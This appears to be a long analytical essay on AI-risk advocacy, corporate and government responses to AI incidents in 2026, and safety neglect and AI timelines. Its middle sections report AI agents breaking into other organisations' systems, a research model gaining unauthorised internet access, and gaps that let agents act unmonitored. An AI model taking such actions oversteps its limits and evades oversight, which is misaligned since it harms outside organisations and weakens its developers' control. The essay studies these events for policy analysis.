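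In July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked another company, more than 1,000 employees of AI developers signed the next appeal, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the speed of automated AI research. They said competition stopped any company or country from slowing down alone.

The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. Amodei signed too, according to Reuters' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the letter, while Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond.

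In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the blogger thezvi called the lab employees' letter the most important open letter in years. He explained that so many people could sign because they were asking for preparations rather than a slowdown, spoke of "pacing" instead of a pause, and did not spell out the threat of extinction. OpenAI replied with similar caution that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

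Amodei published another essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on 12 September. He proposed putting independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace and seeking global cooperation. He committed Anthropic to the evaluators regardless of what others did. Altman promised that OpenAI would match this, and Musk posted "Dario is right", according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry didn't need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

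Trump was the most important person to refuse. That month he posted that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (quoted in Associated Press, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026). Campaigners for a ban were also unhappy with Amodei's proposal. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, thought slowing down on the way to superintelligence would not reduce the danger of extinction.

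| Appeal | Main request | Response from heads of leading AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| January 2015 letter | More research on safe and beneficial AI | DeepMind's founders signed |
| March 2023 letter | Stop training the most powerful models for six months | Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign |
| May 2023 statement | Treat the risk of extinction as a global priority | All three signed |
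| October 2025 letter | Ban superintelligence | None of the three signed |
| July 2026 letter | Develop tools for controlling the pace of AI | Amodei signed and OpenAI agreed |
| September 2026 essay | Admit outside evaluators and coordinate the pace | Altman and Musk agreed |

Company heads endorsed the appeals that let them carry on as before and declined the two that would have made them stop. The September essay proposed letting evaluators work inside companies. Such evaluators can embarrass a company or delay a product, but they would disrupt it far less than a pause.

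Later in September, Altman and Amodei warned the UN Security Council about AI. As heads of two leading companies, they had been among the people advocates most needed to persuade in 2023, but now they were trying to persuade governments. Ambassadors can listen to a briefing without voting on anything, so the event is weak evidence of what their governments believe.

At about the same time, members of Congress were hearing a stronger request from ControlAI, which had spent the preceding months showing offices of both parties a draft law against superintelligence. After Coxon's resignation, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their own bill to ban it. Miotti also quotes Vice President J.D. Vance telling AI companies, "if you’re building Frankenstein, stop", but Vance left the companies to decide whether that described them.

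### Meetings with congressional staff

Advocates can answer objections in a private meeting, which they can't do in an open letter. In May and June 2023, a researcher called Akash, then at the Center for AI Safety, had about 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff. He described them to another LessWrong user in *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*.

He got the meetings mainly by sending short emails to people who worked on technology policy. He had expected them to laugh at the idea of extinction, but many found it plausible, and some were already worried about machines like Skynet, the AI villain of the *Terminator* films. The typical staffer also had something like a hundred priorities and wanted someone to explain what a large language model was.

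The meetings seldom led to action. About 10% of the offices were considering introducing legislation or playing a central part in someone else's. Akash counted roughly four staffers, three Democrats and one Republican, who cared a lot about extinction and could help advance a bill. They accounted for 6% to 8% of the meetings. Many others seemed concerned but had no plans to work on the problem, and were glad that somebody else was thinking about it. Akash remarked that only a certain kind of person hears of a threat to everyone's existence and concludes that they should consider working on it.

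He was cautious about his results because staffers are supposed to be kind to visitors and would never tell him he had wasted their time. One reader who had worked on AI policy in Washington was harsher, writing that offices hire many staffers for their skill at pretending to listen.

Akash also gave these people a milder version of the argument, listing loss of control among other threats and rarely making it his main point. The staffers' openness is therefore only partial evidence of how they would react to a warning of machine takeover. Akash later thought he should have emphasised loss of control more. He also regretted not having a draft bill, since people kept asking whether he had one.

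### ControlAI's briefings in Britain

In January 2023, Michael Cohen, an Oxford doctoral student, told British MPs on a Commons committee that superhuman AI "could kill everyone". The Independent's *‘Superhuman AI’ could cause human extinction, MPs told* reports that the Oxford researchers giving evidence wanted AI regulated like nuclear weapons. ControlAI later took the same message to parliamentarians individually.

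Leticia García Martínez, who leads this work, held over 150 meetings between September 2024 and February 2026. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, she counts 140 of them as first briefings, and in 126 of these she spoke to a parliamentarian in person, not only to staff. Of the first briefings, 42% were with MPs or their offices, 35% with members of the House of Lords, and 22% with members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

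She asked each of them to support a short statement. Early on, several MPs and staffers told her that nobody would put their name to anything containing the word "extinction", but by 5 May 2026, 125 parliamentarians had done so. According to lgonza, 93 of them sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the two houses, and about 48.5% of the politicians who had not already given their support did so after a meeting.

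García Martínez says the first ten supporters were the hardest to find. After 40 or 50, members began introducing her to colleagues, and support spread without her briefing each person. This is some evidence against the general advice in MIRI's *Technical Governance Team* that a podcast heard by hundreds may be a better use of time than a private conversation. A politician who has been persuaded can recruit other politicians, who may trust a colleague more than a podcast.

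The figures also fit that account. If all of the roughly 160 meetings held by May were with people who had not yet signed, a rate of 48.5% would produce about 78 signatures. The other 47 would have come some other way, such as by email.

However, the statement is easier to sign than the word "extinction" suggests. In the first sentence, signatories note that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have called for action on the risk of extinction. That is true, and a sceptic could sign it. In the last sentence, they ask the government to deliver "on its promise" of binding rules for the most powerful AI systems. Labour made that promise in its manifesto, as LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) points out, so a Labour MP who signed was endorsing her own party's policy. The strongest claim is in the middle, where signatories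 agree that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security.

lgonza nevertheless classes the request as a high commitment, and ranks the campaign among the fastest and most efficient in recent British politics. The comparison has some value, since ControlAI had about three people working on Parliament and began with no contacts there. But it comes from members of a group that some ControlAI staff founded, as they openly declare, and ControlAI could comment on the draft. They also start the clock in December 2024, although García Martínez was already asking for support in September. Counting from then turns their sixteen months into about twenty.

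The audience was self-selected too. García Martínez gave first briefings to about 59 MPs or their offices, which is 9% of the 650 in the Commons. MPs who accept a meeting about superintelligence are probably more curious or worried than those who ignore the email, so we shouldn't expect half of the remaining MPs to sign. The number who refused an invitation would help us judge this difference, but lgonza gives only the rate for people who accepted one. ControlAI also had no comparison group of similar politicians it left alone, so it can't separate the campaign's effect from that of other events. García Martínez attributes some of the change to the spread of sexualised deepfakes and the visible speed of AI progress.

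A few parliamentarians have also proposed legislation. In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment that would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, and 11 MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. In September he introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, which ControlAI had drafted, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). The government did not back the bill, and bills of this kind rarely become law. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* considered the bill unlikely to get much further and reported that ministers had also rejected an emergency "kill switch" for AI.

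Ministers held at least 530 meetings about AI with the industry and its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI, by lgonza's count. ControlAI mostly approached backbenchers, which partly explains the gap. In December 2025, when over 100 parliamentarians had backed ControlAI's campaign, the responsible department replied that AI was already regulated, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*.

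Support that takes little commitment can still lead to legislation if enough people give it. In the campaign for Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008, Friends of the Earth got 412 MPs to sign a parliamentary motion, which lgonza describes as a low-commitment act. But those MPs made up 64% of the Commons, and about 200,000 people had written to their MPs. By comparison, ControlAI's supporters make up about 7% of the Commons.

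ControlAI is now repeating the method abroad. According to *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026), the group had briefed 279 lawmakers in several countries and more than 90 congressional offices by March 2026. In Canada it asks for more than it did in Britain. AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI* lists MPs who want their country to negotiate an international ban with inspections. Canadian MPs can't sign that just because they agree with an existing manifesto, so their signatures are better evidence of what they think.

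### Clark's account of the difficulty

In *Import AI 410*, Jack Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, imagines a meeting with a safety advocate from the point of view of a senior policymaker. Her day already includes a land war in Europe, possible inflation, a looming conflict between the United States and China, and seventeen groups planning attacks on the public. An earnest young person with a PhD then tells her that something like a god will arrive in two years and that everyone will die unless she deals with it now. Clark thinks people who say such things often don't realise how crazy they sound.

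If she takes the visitor seriously, she has to learn about AI, which gives her staff another subject to cover when they can't drop any of the old ones. The experts she consults fall into camps. Some tell her AI is mostly hype, others that it is very important and the government should keep out of it, and others that it will probably kill everyone. Each camp thinks the others start from mistaken assumptions, so asking another expert may only add another opinion.

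Every policy would also make enemies for her. Restricting exports of computer chips would anger a rich industry and worsen relations with other countries. A new government institute would need staff or money that other groups want. If she negotiated voluntary promises, the companies would have more people and better information than she has, and critics would say she serves the industry's interests. A law would use up most of her political favours, and opponents would examine its effects for years.

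Even if she does all of this, she can't easily find out whether she was right. She may have prevented a catastrophe that most people never knew about, and the young person with the PhD will probably tell her she did the minimum and ask for more. *Difficulties of Eschatological policy making* (Noosphere89, 2025) describes the problem as a lack of feedback, and adds that the feedback she does get may be corrupted.

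A leader could learn little about whether her safety policy worked by waiting a few years. Say the policy cuts the chance of an AI catastrophe from 2% a year to 1%. The chance of four years without a catastrophe then rises from 92% to 96%. A voter who initially thought the policy was equally likely to work or do nothing should put the chance that it worked at 51% after four years without a catastrophe.

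Clark invented his policymaker, and as an AI company executive he is not a neutral observer of how hard such companies are to regulate. But advocates' reports support much of his description. Akash met staffers with a hundred priorities, and García Martínez writes that British parliamentarians often have only two to five staff. One parliamentarian stopped her halfway through a briefing and said he could "go home very aware and still not know what to do". She has since brought up practical steps earlier in her briefings.

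Disagreement among experts is a weaker excuse for inaction than it appears. If three advisers put the chance of a catastrophe at zero, 1% and 50%, and a policymaker trusts them equally, her own estimate should be the average, 17%, so she shouldn't ignore the danger just because two of them are unconcerned. But their disagreement does protect her politically, because she can cite an expert who agrees with whatever she decides.

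### How to test persuasion on politicians

The political scientists Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff ran an experiment for *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (2023) in which they emailed thousands of American state legislators about AI policy, randomly varying whether the message relied on a story or on expert information. Stories attracted about as much interest as expert information did. The experiment measured engagement with the material, though, and a legislator can click on a link without believing that AI threatens lives.

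ControlAI could learn more by choosing at random which politicians to invite next, then comparing their later votes with those of politicians it did not invite. It would have to count everyone it invited, including those who never replied. If invitations raised the share of MPs supporting a binding amendment from 5% to 10%, a comparison between two halves of the Commons would detect the difference about two times in three. The test would probably understate the effect, because MPs who had a briefing would talk to those who had not. Votes would still be a useful measure, because an MP has something to lose by voting against the party line, and neither ControlAI nor lgonza would have to judge what counted as success.

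### Whether advocates still seldom convince leaders

Muehlhauser's complaint no longer describes what company heads say they believe. The leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all accepted in writing that AI could cause human extinction. It is less clear that anyone convinced them, since Altman and Amodei were worried before they founded their companies. Later appeals mostly gave them a chance to repeat their concerns.

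More politicians believe the warnings about AI than before, but they are probably still a minority. The most powerful clear example is Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, who told a parliamentary committee at the end of November 2026 that AI was in danger of moving beyond human control. The Associated Press reports that he cited an assessment by the government's AI Security Institute and recent progress toward AI that improves itself. ControlAI had briefed the prime minister's office before he took over, but he attributed his concern to officials and events. Advocates may have influenced him indirectly by helping to create the demand for such an institute in 2023. Trump has heard many of the same warnings and says he isn't worried.

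Public endorsement has changed the most. In 2023 almost no legislators had signed a statement about extinction. By 2026 well over a hundred in Britain had, and the heads of rival AI companies publicly agreed that the pace of development needed to be controlled. It is no longer true that safety advocates seldom convince the leaders of AI companies, except at Meta. It is still true of legislators, most of whom have endorsed no such statement, and of the current American president.

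Advocates still seldom persuade leaders to make serious sacrifices. Altman and Amodei have promised to admit outside evaluators, and Burnham has made AI the main goal of Britain's year leading the G20, which takes diplomatic time away from other issues. These are real sacrifices, but small compared with what the danger would justify if these leaders are right about it. OpenAI and Anthropic gave up more when they paused some of their training in the summer of 2026, but they did so after their own systems had misbehaved. Labour promised binding rules in 2024 and had still not introduced a bill when Burnham took office. The LabourList article, whose Labour author supports a ban, blamed the delay on "competing priorities".

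## How companies and governments responded as warning signs appeared

Events since 2023 offer a test of Shulman's argument that leaders will act once the signs of dangerous AI are visible.

Some of the warning signs were gains in ability. OpenAI grades its models by how much harm they could do in cyberattacks. In February 2026 it released the first model it treated as "High", and on 1 September it put a new model, Astra, in the top grade, "Critical". A Critical model can, roughly, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra was the first model to get this grade. Other signs were incidents in which AI systems did something their developers had not permitted.

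### The incidents of 2026

AI agents are systems that carry out long tasks on their own, using tools such as a web browser. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face announced it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's later technical report, the company did not work out until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

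Ten days later, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April. In September, an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access that it was not supposed to have. OpenAI has also been reviewing its agents' earlier actions and has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

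Garfinkel had expected small failures like these to come first, but the companies were slow to notice them. OpenAI took about a week to trace the July attack to its own agents, and by then the victim had already announced the attack. The public learned of Anthropic's earliest breach about three months after it happened. Small failures are useful warnings only if someone is watching for them, and OpenAI's messages to 100 organisations suggest that much went unnoticed at the time.

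### What the companies stopped

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), as soon as the company knew of the warning signs, it stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet tools in its research systems. It then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. The company held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, and was still holding back some smaller runs at the start of September.

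OpenAI had by then restricted another model for a different reason. During limited internal use, the model, which was built for long tasks, failed in new ways that earlier tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access to it and used the failures to write new tests, according to the company's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).

A further slowdown came on 7 August, when OpenAI paused any work on its Astra model that did not meet stricter security rules. It did so because its tests could not rule out that Astra had Critical ability, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. Astra had played no part in the July attack. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber risks. OpenAI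 began releasing Astra in early September, with limits on who could use its full cyber abilities.

OpenAI kept some of its changes after the pauses ended. It now monitors all reinforcement learning and testing in which its most capable models use tools. If the monitoring flags a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. Otherwise, they are supposed to stop the work. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

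Anthropic was less willing to call for a general pause. In mid-August it said its most capable models would not need one as long as developers followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But on 31 August it announced that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

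OpenAI paused training for the second time on 20 September, after the research model reached the internet. The company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted systems, and fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. Training resumed on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* linked the pause to agents that had behaved unexpectedly on government websites, so more than one incident may have prompted it.

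The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. With this decision OpenAI gave up a planned product launch, whereas the summer's pauses had only delayed its training and the release of Astra.

### What governments did

Governments first reacted to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. President Biden signed an executive order on AI oversight in October 2023. Days later Britain hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a nonbinding declaration that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Trump rescinded Biden's order soon after returning to office, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. When governments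 met again in Paris in February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign the joint statement.

The European Union went further by passing a law, the AI Act, which covers general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information from developers, test their models, order a dangerous one off the market and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. Legislators wrote most of these rules after ChatGPT appeared. The powers took effect within weeks of the July attack by coincidence, as legislators had set the date in 2024.

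Some American states have also legislated. California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, makes the largest developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. Illinois has its own AI safety bill, SB 315.

The Trump administration has preferred voluntary measures. In June 2026 the president ordered a voluntary scheme for officials to examine advanced models before release, seemingly because of the models' cyber abilities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). On 29 September he and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor and make an independent board committee responsible for ensuring that problems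 are fixed.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that it has no penalties or supervising agency and doesn't specify what the auditors must test. The companies will also hire their own auditors, which gives auditors who want repeat business a reason to be lenient. Banks similarly hired the agencies that rated their mortgage securities before 2008.

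Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials on 4 October and gave it 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. It had adopted its charter by mid-October, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. On 3 December its members met the companies that signed the AI accord and agreed on dates listed in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies are to hire auditors by 31 December and have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. The wording is weaker for the board committees, which "will aim to" meet by the end of January.

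The Federal Trade Commission, which protects American consumers, is investigating several AI companies. *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, connects the investigation with the summer's incidents. But Axios reported in September that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the July attack, so it may not be a response to that attack.

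Congress had passed no law on the safety of advanced models by early December. In mid-September, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Two weeks later, on the day of the accord, talks between the parties had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

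Democrats won both houses in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If every Democrat backed a safety bill, it would still need votes from four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives.

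The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. That weekend Trump said his country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). He and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November and agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Before the meeting, Bessent also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). None of these measures limits how powerful a system either country may build.

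### Signs and responses compared

The table pairs each response with the warning sign that most plausibly prompted it, although several responses had more than one cause. For the July attack, the delay is counted from 20 July, when OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents.

| Sign | Response | Delay | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (November 2022) | Biden's executive order (October 2023) | 11 months | Partly binding; Trump rescinded it in 2025 |
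| ChatGPT (November 2022) | Bletchley declaration (November 2023) | 11 months | Voluntary |
| ChatGPT (November 2022) | EU powers over general-purpose models (August 2026) | 3 years 8 months | Binding |
| First OpenAI model treated as "High" in cyber ability (February 2026) | US scheme for examining models before release (June 2026) | About 4 months | Voluntary |
| Attack by OpenAI's agents (July 2026) | OpenAI restricted research and paused some training | Restrictions immediate | Voluntary; training pause lasted two weeks, largest run resumed 28 August |
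| Tests of Astra (August 2026) | OpenAI paused some Astra work and delayed its release | Immediate | Voluntary; release began in September |
| Breaches by Anthropic's models (disclosed July 2026) | Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused riskier training | Within about a month of disclosure | Voluntary; training pause lasted several weeks |
| Attack by OpenAI's agents (July 2026) | US–China alert channel (September 2026) | Nearly 10 weeks | Agreement between leaders |
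| Attack by OpenAI's agents (July 2026) | White House accord (September 2026) | 10 weeks | Voluntary |
| OpenAI research model reached the internet (September 2026) | OpenAI's second pause | Immediate | Voluntary; lasted 11 days |
| Internal tests of GPT-6.1 Astra (2026) | OpenAI shelved the October release | Not known | Voluntary |

### Argument or incident

In 2023 governments acted on arguments and on what they saw ChatGPT do, without waiting for an accident. Most responses in 2026 came after an incident, and came much faster.

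OpenAI told reporters in August that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the incident had underlined the urgency, according to Fortune (2026). That may be true, since Astra's test results were another reason for the safeguards. But the two-week pause seems more like a direct reaction, because OpenAI's own account says it came after the incident and was meant to give the company time to harden its training systems.

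The Astra slowdown is better evidence that argument can work. OpenAI had published danger thresholds in 2023, when no model was near the highest threshold for cyberattacks. When OpenAI could no longer rule out that Astra had reached that level, it already had a policy that called for stronger safeguards. The people who had argued for such thresholds therefore got a response before Astra harmed anyone. But OpenAI wrote the thresholds, ran most of the tests and decided when its safeguards were good enough to continue.

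Arguments may also affect what leaders do, even when an incident determines when they act. In a September essay, Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, and 17 days later the accord included outside auditors. The incidents alone did not suggest that remedy. If no proposals had already been circulating, officials in a hurry might have chosen a less useful remedy or none.

If salience explains the responses, concern should fade as the incidents recede. Something like that happened after Bletchley, but it is too early to say whether it will happen again, and the first evidence is ambiguous. In a November exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data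 centres. But the poll question combined AI with data centres, which many people dislike for the electricity and water they use, whether or not they fear that AI will escape control.

### What limited the responses

OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public when they decided how much to pause. A long pause might have alarmed investors, but so would another attack on somebody else's systems. Their commercial interest therefore favoured a short pause and a real repair, which is roughly what OpenAI did. Commercial interest gives a company much less reason to spend months guarding against a danger that has not yet appeared.

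Trump's reasons for refusing regulation were also partly economic. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that he sees AI as critical for competition with other countries and as an engine of the American stock market. In a speech in Shenzhen, he said that AI was almost entirely good but had some bad elements that needed careful management, and he rejected any global regulation that might restrain it, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. This speech fits the competing-goals explanation better than his September denial did, because he admitted to some danger and still put leadership first.

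At the same meeting, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The speech commits him to very little, but it makes it harder for Americans to assume that China would refuse to discuss limits. They could find out whether it would by proposing limits that both sides could inspect.

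Institutional inertia is easier to see in Congress, where some members who say they want to regulate AI are arguing over which committees should do it. Senator John Hickenlooper, a Democrat, proposed a special Senate committee on AI because he thought there had been too little progress since his party set up a working group three years earlier. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, replied that taking the subject away from existing committees "makes no sense", though he hoped the parties could agree on catastrophic risk. Lau and colleagues cite a November Semafor report that some incoming Democratic committee leaders in the House were lobbying against a similar panel to protect their own jurisdictions.

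Congress can move faster when a danger fits a policy it already has. In late October The New York Times reported that American officials had concluded that a businesswoman close to Nvidia's chief executive was a Chinese intelligence asset, an accusation China calls groundless. Within weeks, members of both parties were pushing to add stricter chip export controls to the year-end defence bill. Export controls and the committees responsible for them already existed, whereas preventing AI agents from attacking other companies had no established place in federal law.

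### Two readings of the record

The first reason for optimism is how quickly companies and governments responded. OpenAI paused major training for about 25 of the 73 days between 20 July and 1 October, although no law required it to. It also gave up a planned release and accepted a lasting loss of computing power. Within ten weeks of OpenAI tracing the July attack to its agents, the United States and China had agreed on an alert channel, and six rival companies had signed the same commitments. By comparison, the ozone treaty came two years after the discovery of the ozone hole.

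An optimist can also defend the pauses for being temporary, since a company that stops to repair something ought to start again once it has repaired it. Voluntary measures also sometimes lead to laws, because legislators can copy what companies have already shown to be practical. Audits under the accord, for example, could give Congress a standard to make compulsory.

A pessimist would point out that OpenAI decided for itself when its repairs were good enough. Boeing could not do that with the 737 MAX. After two crashes, aviation authorities grounded the aircraft, and American regulators did not let it fly again for 20 months. OpenAI's judgement in August was not reassuring. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August under new security rules, and 23 days later a research model got onto the internet.

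On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that evaluate AI safety, reported several further weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. Agents could have used one to take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes.

The 25 days also amount to only about 7% of a year. If OpenAI's progress depends on steady training, the pauses delayed its next advances by less than a month. Apart from the powers the European Union had already scheduled, every response to the 2026 signs in the table is a voluntary measure or an agreement between leaders.

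The two readings agree on most of the facts, and both are partly right. The companies have been quick to fix faults that everyone could see, especially faults that harmed other businesses and could lead to legal claims against the companies. That is encouraging if future failures are equally visible and come early enough to fix. It is less reassuring about an AI that behaves well until it has the chance to do serious damage, because no earlier incident would force a pause.

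### Whether the responses match the danger

Several people who signed the accord have warned of a far larger danger than a break-in at another company. According to AP, Amodei said in 2025 that there was a one in four chance of AI turning out "really, really badly", and Musk warned in 2023 that it could destroy civilisation.

Amodei's 25% chance of things going "really badly" may include outcomes short of extinction. Suppose extinction accounts for only a fifth of it, or a 5% chance that everyone dies. With eight billion people alive, that is 400 million deaths on average. A precaution that removed a thousandth of this risk would save 400,000 lives on average, so someone who believed these numbers should give up a great deal for even small improvements in safety. A 20% monitoring overhead and a few weeks of lost training are modest by that standard.

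The calculation does not prove that a company should stop on its own. A pause that only lets a less careful rival take the lead may save nobody, and delaying AI also delays any medicines it might help discover. Amodei has asked for much stricter rules than the accord contains, so the administration is responsible for much of the gap between his warnings and the accord.

But a company can bind itself more tightly than the accord does without a law or its rivals' consent. It could publish its auditors' findings in full, or give an outside body the power to decide when training may resume after an incident. Under either commitment, it would have to stop while others continued only if something had already gone wrong.

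## Whether safety gets too little attention for how soon advanced AI is expected

A problem is neglected if it receives less work than its size and urgency justify. People who say the world neglects AI safety usually begin with how few researchers work on it, but a small number doesn't prove much by itself. Few people watch for asteroids, for example, and that may be enough. People who claim neglect also need to estimate how much work AI safety should receive, which depends partly on how soon advanced AI is likely to arrive.

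### A rule for how much work is enough

Suppose that each doubling of safety work adds the same amount to the chance of success. These are the logarithmic returns that Cotton-Barratt assumed when he compared early and late work. Let *x* be the amount of work, *p* the probability that the world will need it, and *V* the value of success, scaled by how much difference a doubling makes. One more unit of work then adds *pV*/*x* to the expected benefit, so it is worth paying for as long as this exceeds its cost, *c*. The best amount of work, *X*, is where the two are equal:

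*X* = *pV*/*c*.

The ratio *X*/*x* measures neglectedness. If it is 1, the problem gets the right amount of work, and if it is 4, the problem gets a quarter of what it should.

The best amount of work is proportional to *p*. To use invented numbers, suppose the chance of human-level AI within ten years rises from 5% to 40%, while the chance that it would be dangerous stays the same. The justified amount of work then rises eightfold, so if a field of 500 people was the right size before, it should now have 4,000. If it has only doubled to 1,000, it is a quarter of the size it should be.

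The world needs the work only if AI arrives in the period the work is meant for and would do serious harm without that work. So *p* is the probability of that timing multiplied by the probability of that harm, and halving either one halves the justified amount.

### How soon people now expect advanced AI

Three groups published forecasts in 2026 that differ by more than twenty years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May survey of its regular panel. The forecasting site Metaculus combines the predictions of about 1,900 people, and the forecast used here is from late October. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November, gives new forecasts from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*.

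| Forecasters | What has to arrive | When | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | A commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | Median 2050; 25% by 2039 | It arrives before 2100, which the median expert thinks 80% likely |
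| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | Median 2047 | The same, also 80% likely |
| Metaculus | A single system that passes several tests, including a two-hour conversation with judges who try to tell it from a person | Median November 2030; middle half from March 2028 to October 2036 | None |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI researchers so good that a company would rather have them alone than the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
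| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks, able to automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |

Lifland and colleagues think AI may well beat top experts more than two decades before the institute's experts expect it to beat a professional at the 90th percentile. Beating top experts is harder, so different definitions don't explain the gap.

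The institute also asked an unusual question: what was the chance that more than half of the panel would agree that AGI existed? Panel members were therefore partly predicting each other's opinions. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticised the institute for reporting answers to an earlier question of this kind as ordinary probabilities, and the institute changed its wording.

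Recent events favour the shorter forecasts. The institute's experts predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80% success. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added to its chart a model that had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared eighteen months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts also underestimated it, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving a famous open problem in mathematics by the end of 2027. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although mathematicians have yet to confirm the proof.

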